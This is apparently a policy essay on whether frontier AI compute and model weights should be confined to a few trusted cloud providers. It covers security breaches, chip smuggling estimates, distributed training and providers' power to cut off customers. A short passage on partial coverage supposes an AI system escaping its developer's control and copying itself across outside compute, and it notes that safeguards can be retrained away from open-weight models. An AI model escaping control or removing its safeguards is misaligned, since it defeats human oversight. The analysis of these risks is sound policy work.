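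Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of security at hyperscalers and neoclouds. The closest evidence is a warning to large companies in a US government review that the smaller firms they buy may have weaker security and give attackers a way into the parent company. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't measure any neocloud's security. Microsoft also rents some capacity from neoclouds, so approving Microsoft would guarantee little unless the approval also covered the buildings where the weights are stored.

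Certification is easier with fewer companies because inspectors can spend longer on each. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required FedRAMP High, but that is only one of dozens of measures in RAND's benchmark for SL4, so a provider could hold the certificate and still be far from SL4. A careful neocloud could also earn the certificate.

A stronger argument is that using fewer providers can reduce the number of copies to defend, which helps even if large providers are no better at security. RAND recommends keeping weights in a small number of controlled and monitored systems, because a thief can target the most poorly defended copy. If a laboratory keeps its weights with three providers, each with an independent 5% yearly chance of breach, its yearly chance of having them stolen is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With one such provider, it is 5%.

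*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that confining an advanced model's weights to a few data centres could also let countries monitor how the model is used. Another country would need to be able to check the security of those sites, and protection against the strongest states could take many years to build.

A few trusted providers could still hold many copies of a model's weights. Anthropic has contracts with three hyperscalers, all of which would presumably qualify as trusted. A single provider may also keep copies in many cities to answer users quickly. A rule meant to reduce the risk of theft would have to limit the number of copies or the number of places that may hold them.

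### The intrusion into Microsoft's email service

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. They also downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department. The most detailed account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that the US government had set up to study major cyber incidents.

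The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that a user had logged in. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had planned to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for personal accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for business and government accounts as well. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any account on the service worldwide.

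The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed, through an alert the department had built on a type of activity log that Microsoft then sold only with a more expensive licence. British victims didn't have those logs, which made it harder for their government to check what had happened. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It had published a likely explanation in September 2023, soon found that it had no evidence for part of it, and took six months to correct it.

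The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Among other decisions, it criticised Microsoft's choice in 2021, after a large outage, to stop replacing its signing keys by hand even though no automatic system was ready to take over. A company with so many customers is under heavy pressure to avoid outages, whereas RAND's SL5 benchmark puts security well ahead of availability. That pressure is a weakness of using a general-purpose cloud to guard frontier weights.

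Other large providers had better defences of this kind. Google kept a record of many of the login credentials it issued, so it could recognise a forgery. Amazon and Oracle gave each customer separate keys. Microsoft would have been near the top of any list of trusted providers chosen by size in 2023, yet it lacked protections that the other three companies in the review had. The review therefore shows that a company's size is poor evidence of its security, though not that large companies are bad at security.

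Email is also different from model weights, and the board reported no theft of weights. The case is relevant to the administration systems that a cloud company uses across many customers. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, and later said the hackers had reached some of its source code and internal systems.

Microsoft cancelled the stolen key within weeks of learning about the first intrusion, fixed the flaw, replaced its other keys and improved its monitoring. In November 2023 it announced a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, writes that he has seen significant effort by Microsoft to replace outdated systems and strengthen its basic security. He served on the board and knew the earlier problems well, but he gives no measurement of the results. The board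 had recommended that a US agency check the major cloud companies' practices every year and publish its findings. Those findings would be better evidence for choosing trusted providers than any company's account of its own progress.

### Four providers or one?

Even if a large provider is safer, a breach there could do more damage. For example, four laboratories could each keep one model with a different provider, each of which has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, or all four could use one provider with a 2% chance. This example assumes that the four providers' breaches are independent and that a thief who breaches a provider gets every model it holds.

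| Yearly result | Four providers | One provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of models stolen | 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 | 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% | 2% |
| Chance of losing all four | 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000 | 0.02, or 1 in 50 |

If the first theft does most of the damage, the single provider is far better. A terrorist group that wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model and would gain little more from three similar ones. The single provider is also better if every theft does the same amount of harm.

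But losing all four at once could be much worse than four separate thefts. After one theft, the other laboratories can check their own systems for the same weakness, and they may still have better models than the thief. If all four models are stolen at once, no laboratory gets that warning, and a rival state could catch up with the whole industry in a day.

If losing one, two or three models causes one, two or three units of harm, and losing all four causes *M* units, the expected yearly harm is about 0.20 with four providers and 0.02 × *M* with one. The single provider is therefore worse only if losing all four models together is more than about ten times as bad as losing one. Someone worried mainly about criminals would probably put *M* well below 10, while someone worried about a sudden change in the balance of power between states could reasonably put it higher.

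The result also depends on the 2% figure, which may not hold after the move to one provider, because a company that holds all four models is a more attractive target. Suppose each percentage is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and that thieves who used to make one attempt a year on each of the four providers now make all four on the remaining one. Its yearly chance of a breach rises to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, and the expected number of stolen models rises to 0.31, compared with 0.20 for four weaker providers. To keep the expected number at 0.20, the provider would have to hold each attempt to a 1.3% chance of success.

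The four-provider column is too optimistic for a different reason, which is that real providers buy many of the same chips and use some of the same software. If one shared flaw had a 1% yearly chance of exposing all of them, it would raise the yearly chance of losing all four models to about 1 in 100. Using several providers protects against a shared flaw only if their systems differ.

Isolation between customers can change the comparison more than any of the factors above. Suppose a thief who breaches the single provider is certain to get one laboratory's model and gets each of the other three independently with probability *r*. The expected number of thefts per year is then 0.02 × (1 + 3*r*), and the annual chance of losing all four models is 0.02 × *r*³. With no isolation, *r* is 1 and the figures are those in the table. If *r* is 10%, expected thefts fall to 0.026 a year and the chance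 of losing all four falls to 1 in 50,000. If *r* is about 7%, the chance of losing all four is the same as with four independent providers, 1 in 160,000.

For Microsoft's email service in 2023, *r* was close to 1 because one key could open nearly every account. The board recommended tying keys to individual customers, as Amazon and Oracle already did, and replacing them often so that a stolen key soon stops working. A regulator could test the isolation between customers by hiring professional hackers, giving them control of one customer's area, and having them try to reach another's.

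## How much compute lies outside the trusted providers

A provider can protect and check only what runs on its own machines, however well it isolates its customers. The case for trusted providers therefore depends on its second premise, that governments can keep most of the compute that matters with approved companies.

### Coverage of what?

Coverage is the fraction of some total that approved providers account for, and it varies widely with the choice of total. For coverage of all chips, the total is every AI accelerator in the world. For coverage of frontier training, it is only the compute used to build the most capable models. For coverage of dangerous use, it is the cases in which AI contributes to serious harm, however little compute each takes.

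If the approved list had consisted of the five American hyperscalers, it would have covered about 71% of all chips at the end of 2025. Coverage would have been higher for the leading American developers. The top five used 6.1 million H100-equivalents for research, training and inference. SpaceXAI supplied about 620,000 of these for itself, and some came from CoreWeave, which owned about 800,000 in total. The hyperscalers therefore supplied between 77% and 90% of the 6.1 million.

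That range makes the proposal look better than it should, because it counts Google and Meta as providers to their own laboratories. It also leaves out Chinese developers. Poleg reports in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. An American list of trusted providers does not cover anything Chinese developers train on their own chips in China.

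Nobody can calculate what share of dangerous use the trusted providers cover, because nobody has a count of the cases. The share could be far below 71%, since a criminal with one server has almost none of the world's compute but still counts as one case of harm.

### The 29%

The table divides up what the five hyperscalers did not own at the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
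|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 0.8 million | 4% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.6 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, from legal imports and domestic production | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| Smuggled chips in China | 0.66 million (90% range 0.29–1.6 million) | 3% |
| Everyone else | About 2.7 million | 14% |

Approving CoreWeave and SpaceX would raise coverage to about 78%. Each further approval would add less. The last row mixes small neoclouds with state-backed projects, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't count separately. If 50 owners shared that compute equally, each would have about 54,000 H100-equivalents. Matching GPT-4's training compute in 90 days takes around 7,700 H100s at 34% utilisation, so the average owner could do several such runs at once.

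The amount of compute outside the hyperscalers' control can also grow while their percentage share stays the same. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the hyperscalers still held 71% of the world's roughly 44 million H100-equivalents by July 2026, the amount outside their control had grown from nearly 6 million to about 13 million.

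### What Chinese companies can use

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips by how Chinese companies obtained them. It estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese buyers had legally imported about 460,000, and Chinese manufacturers, mostly Huawei, had made about 904,000. These two figures are firmer than the total because they draw on company filings and sales data.

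The other two parts, 452,000 smuggled and 1.03 million rented abroad, are medians from simulations that repeatedly drew a random value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range. A companion article started from the workloads that Chinese companies needed to run and also reached about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk admits that this method involves much more guessing, so the agreement may be partly luck.

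Excluding the rented chips, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents were in China, or 9% of the world total. This is close to the 10% in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and production data.

The rented chips are harder to classify. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Malaysia that involves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Oracle, one of the five hyperscalers. If the measure is ownership, Oracle's chips count as covered even when a Chinese company uses them, but an approved provider's chips are only really covered if the provider checks who is using them. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what percentage of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer. King (2026) writes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's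 compute by over 60%.

A newer estimate comes from IFP, as reported by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. IFP expected Chinese companies to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with about 24% rented abroad and 22% smuggled. If the trends before the November export rule had continued, the total would have reached 8.8 million a year later.

### Counting smuggled chips

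Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling from both ends of the route. At the export end, it adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowers this total to account for allegations that may be false and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its middle guess is that a quarter of diversion is detected, but it treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible, and that range alone changes the estimate eightfold.

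The Chinese-side estimate is the number of black-market sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) multiplied by the number of chips each one sold (usually between about 200 and 12,000 a year), plus an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers. Its median is 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the export-side estimate, and the blended estimate is 660,000.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total: an indictment over servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and Megaspeed, where an Nvidia audit failed to find about 50,000 of 136,000 chips. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the missing chips in other warehouses. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total drops to about 171,000. Epoch AI's model already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's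 missing chips reached China.

Other estimates fall within Epoch AI's range but provide little independent support for it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk based its figure on that estimate, and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method for the Chinese side of its analysis.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimated in November that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). The estimate comes from the firm's own model of where AI chips are made and where they go, and it excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

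OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If SemiAnalysis counts only the chips' power and not that of cooling and other equipment, the number could be about twice as high. The lower figure is double Epoch AI's median but within its range, and SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of an additional year of smuggling.

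In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supported the claim with public trade statistics. China's customs office records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan's records the country they are shipped to. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

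Ordinary servers fall under the same customs code as AI servers, so much of this trade could be legal. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the machines contain AI chips, since those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. They put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026. A high price is good evidence that a machine is an AI server, but it does not identify the chips inside or show whether the seller had a licence, so calling the public data infallible, as they do, is too strong.

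Narrower methods give much smaller totals. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Using six months of government records, C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. It counted only chips named in the documents, and smugglers have an incentive to avoid naming them, so its total is a minimum.

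SemiAnalysis has also tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The summary does not list the deals or show whether the total is the full value of the contracts or a year's revenue. The total covers lost or postponed sales, so it can't be added to the smuggling estimates. Some of the delayed projects may still go ahead with a licence or with other customers.

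### Why coverage shrinks

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Better hardware explains only part of this, since Epoch AI found that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The remaining factor of ten (13 divided by 1.3) comes from sources such as smaller models, more efficient software and lower profit margins.

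If the whole factor of ten came from needing fewer operations, a service that needs 760 H100s today, about the threshold in the November rule, would need 76 after a year and eight after two, few enough to fit in a single server. A regulator trying to keep covering the same ability would have to lower the threshold tenfold every year, and would soon be checking universities and small businesses. The number of chips needed probably falls more slowly than this, because some of the price cuts come from competition, and because a benchmark score is easier to reproduce cheaply than a model's full range of abilities.

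Anyone with suitable hardware can run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, without a cloud provider. The largest need a server with several accelerators, but developers can compress smaller ones to run on a personal computer. No provider can cut off that computer's owner by closing an account, and the owner can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Ansari rated 20 methods of overseeing AI systems while they run and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. But that rating applies to models on commercial clouds, and the methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None was adequate against a state that ran the model itself.

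Developers can also spread training over several sites. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step. With newer methods, each site trains separately for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their work. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabits a second. If a step lasts 10 seconds, exchanging weights after every step is impractical, but exchanging them every 500 steps adds only about 3% to the training time.

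Large developers have trained frontier models across several of their own data centres, connected by fast private links. Groups connected only by the ordinary internet have trained models with tens of billions of weights, but with a small fraction of the compute a frontier model takes. For now, the 14% of compute outside the trusted providers is too scattered for frontier training. It becomes more useful to a developer avoiding oversight as methods for training across separate sites improve.

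ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This argument seems unconvincing for a large cluster in a single building in Malaysia, because the chips there exchange results mainly with each other. The engineers in Beijing only have to send instructions and collect the finished model.

### Do strict gates create new suppliers?

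A rule can also reduce coverage by driving away the customers it was meant to control. A laboratory that moves to a Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia, for example, is no longer subject to any American checks. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers partly for this reason, and Patel and colleagues argue similarly for letting Chinese laboratories keep renting chips outside China.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese customers are moving to domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) noted that Chinese companies had begun running strong open-weight models on domestic chips, and training some on them, as US export controls tightened. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 86% more than a year earlier, while Nvidia's share of shipments fell to 34%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in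 AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026).

But the Chinese government has been pushing in the same direction. When the US allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip to China in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of the more powerful H200s entered mainland China in the 11 months after Washington permitted those sales. Most customers did not return when the US allowed sales again, so American rules can't be the only cause of the shift.

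The stronger evidence against displacement is that China cannot yet make enough chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites IFP's estimate that US production in 2026 will equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's only 62,000 to 160,000. IFP's figure for Huawei looks low next to IDC's count of 572,000 chips shipped in half a year. A recent Huawei chip is equivalent to between a third and three-quarters of an H100, depending on the model, so those half-year shipments equal roughly 190,000 to 440,000 H100s, while IFP's range for the whole year equals about 155,000 to 400,000.

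Even at twice the highest half-year figure, Huawei would make about 5% as much computing power as IFP expects from the United States. Replacing the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that IFP expected Chinese companies to rent abroad would take more than Huawei's entire output for the year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia, from under 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to around 1% in 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026), Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

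The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips rose to $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Few buyers would pay that if they could get a good Chinese substitute. In the short term, strict access controls seem more likely to push customers towards smugglers than towards Huawei, but either way the trusted providers would cover less of the world's compute.

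Other countries now also have a motive to look for Chinese suppliers. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related projects. Huawei could hardly supply those countries while its customers in China are short of chips. The argument that restrictions will push buyers to Chinese suppliers is therefore weak for the next couple of years, but it would become much stronger if China solved its memory shortage.

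### How much time partial coverage buys

Supporters can accept most of this and reply that partial coverage still delays others from catching up with the frontier. A simple model gives a sense of how long. Suppose a new ability requires an amount of compute *C*, and the largest amount that anyone outside the approved providers can put together is *S*. If outsiders' compute grows by a factor *g* each year while the requirement falls by a factor *e*, they catch up after

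*T* = ln(*C*/*S*) / ln(*g* × *e*) years.

If *g* is 2.5, the current growth in chip sales, and *e* is assumed to be 3, outsiders with a tenth of the necessary compute catch up in about 14 months, and those with a hundredth in about 27 months. Each further tenfold cut in their compute adds about 14 months, so making coverage nearly complete delays them far more than raising it from 71% to 78%.

In this model, cutting off all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad would reduce their expected compute at the end of 2026 by 24% and delay them by less than two months. Removing smuggled chips as well would increase the delay to just under four months, though chips already in China can't be recovered through export rules. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, describes a somewhat larger effect, in which the American lead grows from between three and six months to nine months.

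Individual companies could be delayed by more than the national average. 정 reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects to go more than a year between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses access to compute abroad. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has had trouble finishing a model it planned to release in November.

Such a delay helps against dangers that first appear in the most capable models and need a lot of compute. Examples are a race to train a system that its developers can't control, or a state running millions of copies of a model for military research. A few months can also help if defenders use them, for instance by using a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have one as good.

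Routing compute through trusted providers is much less useful against harm that takes little compute. Someone who wants help with a pathogen may need only a few hundred answers from one model. Covering frontier training can delay the arrival of an open-weight model that can give those answers, but once one is available, the approved providers can't prevent its use by refusing service. Similarly, a system that escapes its developer's control and copies itself between machines could keep running on any small part of the compute outside those providers.

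## The power to refuse or cut off service

A cloud provider can stop a customer who needs thousands of accelerators by refusing service. The case for trusted providers relies on this power to halt dangerous training runs, but a provider can also use it to halt lawful ones, and so can any government that can give the provider orders.

### Three grounds for refusal

Sometimes the law requires a provider to refuse service, for example under sanctions, export rules or a court order. The government usually has to publish the rule or name the target, and the target can sue. The provider has little discretion, since disobeying could bring a fine or prosecution.

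A provider can also refuse service under its own terms, which list forbidden uses, and it decides whether a customer has broken them. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls such decisions private governance when they set socially important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. He argues that the danger to human rights is greatest when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, the decisions are opaque, and no effective review exists. For frontier developers, a short list of approved providers would almost inevitably make the service important and the provider hard to replace. Whether decisions were also opaque and without effective review would depend on whether providers had to give reasons and hear appeals.

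The third ground is informal pressure, in which an official hints at lost contracts or an investigation and the provider then finds a reason to drop the customer. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret US diplomatic cables, a day after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff asked the company about it. Amazon denied that a government inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this was true, because a company that gave in to pressure would also have good reason to cite its terms. Pressure is also the hardest ground to challenge, since there may be no order for a court to examine.

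### The arithmetic of a ban

Suppose someone wants to deny a customer all large-scale compute. The ban fails if even one capable provider ignores it. If each of *n* providers obeys with probability *q*, independently of the others, the ban holds with probability *q*ⁿ. The middle column of the table uses *q* = 0.9.

| Providers | Chance the ban holds if they decide independently | Chance if there is also a 50% chance that all obey together |
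|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% |
| 5 | 59% | 80% |
| 30 | 4% | 52% |

These figures are the same for a ban on a terrorist group and a ban on an opposition newspaper. To see what follows, let a fraction *u* of all bans be unjust, and let an unjust ban that holds do *k* times as much harm as a just one does good. The expected benefit of each ban is then

*q*ⁿ × (1 − *u* − *uk*).

The number of providers appears only in the first factor, so it can strengthen or weaken the effect of bans but cannot make a harmful policy beneficial. Under these assumptions, the case for having few providers depends on how good the bans are likely to be. If one ban in ten is unjust, for example, the benefit is positive as long as *k* is below 9, so fewer providers are better unless *k* is higher than that, in which case more are better.

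The number of providers affects just and unjust bans differently if providers can recognise an unjust ban and are willing to resist it. If each provider obeys a just ban 99% of the time and an unjust one 70% of the time, then with three providers, just bans hold 97% of the time and unjust ones 34%. With 30 providers, just bans still hold 74% of the time, while an unjust one holds about once in 44,000 attempts. A large market would then defeat nearly all unjust bans, but also about a quarter of just ones. An approval scheme that removes disobedient providers from the list pushes the probability of obeying either kind of ban towards 100%, which removes this protection against unjust bans.

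The assumption that providers decide independently is the weakest one here. The five American hyperscalers answer to the same government, so a sanctions order reaches all of them on the same day. The last column of the table allows for this by adding a 50% chance of a common order that everyone obeys. With that chance included, 30 providers offer much less protection than the simple formula implies. Providers also share suppliers. If Nvidia threatened to withhold its next chips from anyone who served a certain customer, dozens of neoclouds might comply together. Providers' influence on each other can also help the customer, since one company's open refusal to obey may encourage others to refuse.

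The formula should also count only providers able to serve the customer. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used more compute than CoreWeave owned. For a developer of that size, *n* is at most five, however many neoclouds exist. Limiting access to a short list of trusted providers would therefore make such a developer only slightly easier to cut off. A lawful start-up that needs 500 chips would lose much more, because it can now choose from dozens of suppliers.

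### Which governments can reach a data centre

A state has two main legal grounds for regulating a data centre. The territorial principle lets it regulate what happens inside its borders. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own companies wherever they operate, so the US can regulate an American company running a data centre in Frankfurt. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 relies on the nationality principle to let US investigators demand data from American companies even if the data is stored abroad.

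Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far such hooks extend. They searched country by country with Perplexity, an AI search tool, then checked and recorded the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the US. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclosed their chips, so the researchers used investment, which totaled $360 billion, as a stand-in for compute.

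| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects but accounted for almost half of the investment, because their recorded spending per project was about four times as high as for all the others.

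The largest gap in the data is that the operator is unknown for 36% of the investment. The American share would be 48% if American companies operated none of it and 84% if they operated all of it. Richardson and colleagues note that American companies account for about 75% of the investment whose operator is known. The American share could also look too high because China publishes little about its data centres, some planned projects may never open, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing in different countries. The paper overstates the share of investment operated by foreign companies, which it puts at about 53% by adding the whole Chinese 5% to the American 48%. Only about 1% was for Chinese-run projects outside China, so the foreign share was about 49%.

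Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could reach. They start with the 54% located in the United States, a figure from Synergy Research Group, and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. Using the AI share of 56% instead of 48% gives 80%. But Synergy's figure covers hyperscale companies' data centres in general. Replacing it with Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of recently delivered AI compute is in the US would raise the total to 88%. That is probably too high, because about 9% of the world's AI compute was in China at the end of 2025, so American companies would have to operate over four-fifths of the compute outside the US and China.

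These percentages don't measure control. If Washington ordered Microsoft to drop a customer in Frankfurt and a German court ordered it to continue, Microsoft would have to break one country's law. Richardson and colleagues expect such claims to require negotiation with the host country, and the outcome would also depend on how far the company cooperates. Still, a provider can usually disable an account from its headquarters, so the US order would probably take effect before the German court met.

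Many countries have no AI data centres to regulate. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, checked where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered Nvidia's AI chips in October 2023. Only 39 countries and territories had any of these companies' data-centre regions, and only 30 had regions with the chips. The researchers divided the world into three groups:

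- The "Compute North" consists of the US, China and 15 others with chips suited to training, the A100 or H100.
- The "Compute South" is 13 countries that had only the older V100, which is more useful for running finished models.
- The "Compute Desert" is everywhere else, including all of the world's poorer countries on the International Monetary Fund's classification.

In the census, only the United States and the Netherlands offered the H100. The census is now old, and it left out Google's TPUs, private clusters and smaller cloud companies. It also didn't show the number of chips in each region, a figure cloud companies treat as highly confidential, so a region with a few dozen A100s counted the same as one with thousands.

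A country in the third group can lose access to AI because of a decision made elsewhere, and has no facility of its own to inspect or seize. A country that hosts a data centre has more power to stop work there than to keep it going. For example, the Dutch police could close a Microsoft building near Amsterdam, but they couldn't make engineers in Seattle keep its software running.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

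The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. In February 2025, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, President Trump signed an order under which the US sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

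Microsoft said in a statement that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Both sides agree that Khan lost his account and that the court as a whole kept its service, but they still dispute who made the decision. Briefly's news summary *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to a committee of the British Parliament for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the case, and that it maintains the ICC itself decided which users had access. Even if that is right, the court decided under the threat of American penalties.

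On 18 August 2026 the US increased its pressure on the International Criminal Court by adding the court's president, Tomoko Akane, to its sanctions list (OFAC, *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation*, 2026). OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, gave anyone with ongoing business with the newly listed people until 17 September to end it (*General License No. 12*, 2026).

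Suppliers and the International Criminal Court began cutting ties before the US had imposed any sanctions on the court as an institution. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, ended its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). Reports conflict on whether Microsoft or the court ended their relationship. Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, says Microsoft did. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), a Dutch agency report, says the court stopped using Microsoft's software because it was preparing for further sanctions.

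On 9 October the US imposed sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cripple the court's ability to operate. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it.

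The Treasury made a significant exception. It issued four licences the same day, which the sanctions law blog Mr. Sanctions lists in *October 9, 2026* (2026), and one of them permits certain transactions involving telecommunications and enterprise software. That licence has no end date and lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software, according to Sputnik's *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying a Dutch newspaper's report, and its account fits the licence's title. It's less clear whether "enterprise software" would include rented AI accelerators.

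By that point, fear of a ban had already led the court to lose ProcoliX and stop using Microsoft's software, though the ban itself required neither. The software licence also leaves the court dependent on the US government, because the Treasury can normally withdraw a general licence at any time. A broader licence, which lets the court keep operating, gives the US bargaining power because it expires after 180 days, in early April 2027. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the State Department said this period was meant to give the court's member countries time to show progress in addressing American concerns.

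The case also shows an advantage of refusing service because the law requires it, which is that the people affected can challenge the government in court. The US sanctions rest on a dated order and an official list, and MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the court's judges are suing the US government over the sanctions on them. Nobody could bring a similar case over ProcoliX's decision, since the company acted before any order required it to.

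### Nayara Energy and an Israeli military unit

American companies can also cut off customers because of European rules. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds about 49%. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's access to email and other services. Nayara objected that it had paid for its licences, that Microsoft had acted without notice, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services at the end of the month, before the court ruled.

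Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about keeping the service running. Whether EU law required an American company to cut off an Indian one is still unsettled. But the case shows a drawback of relying on a few global providers. A company that does business in every large market has something to lose in each, so its customers may face the combined sanctions of all those governments. An Indian provider with no European business would have had little reason to suspend Nayara's service.

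Microsoft has also withdrawn services to enforce its own terms of service. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that a review had found evidence for parts of the report. He said Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued to provide the ministry with other services.

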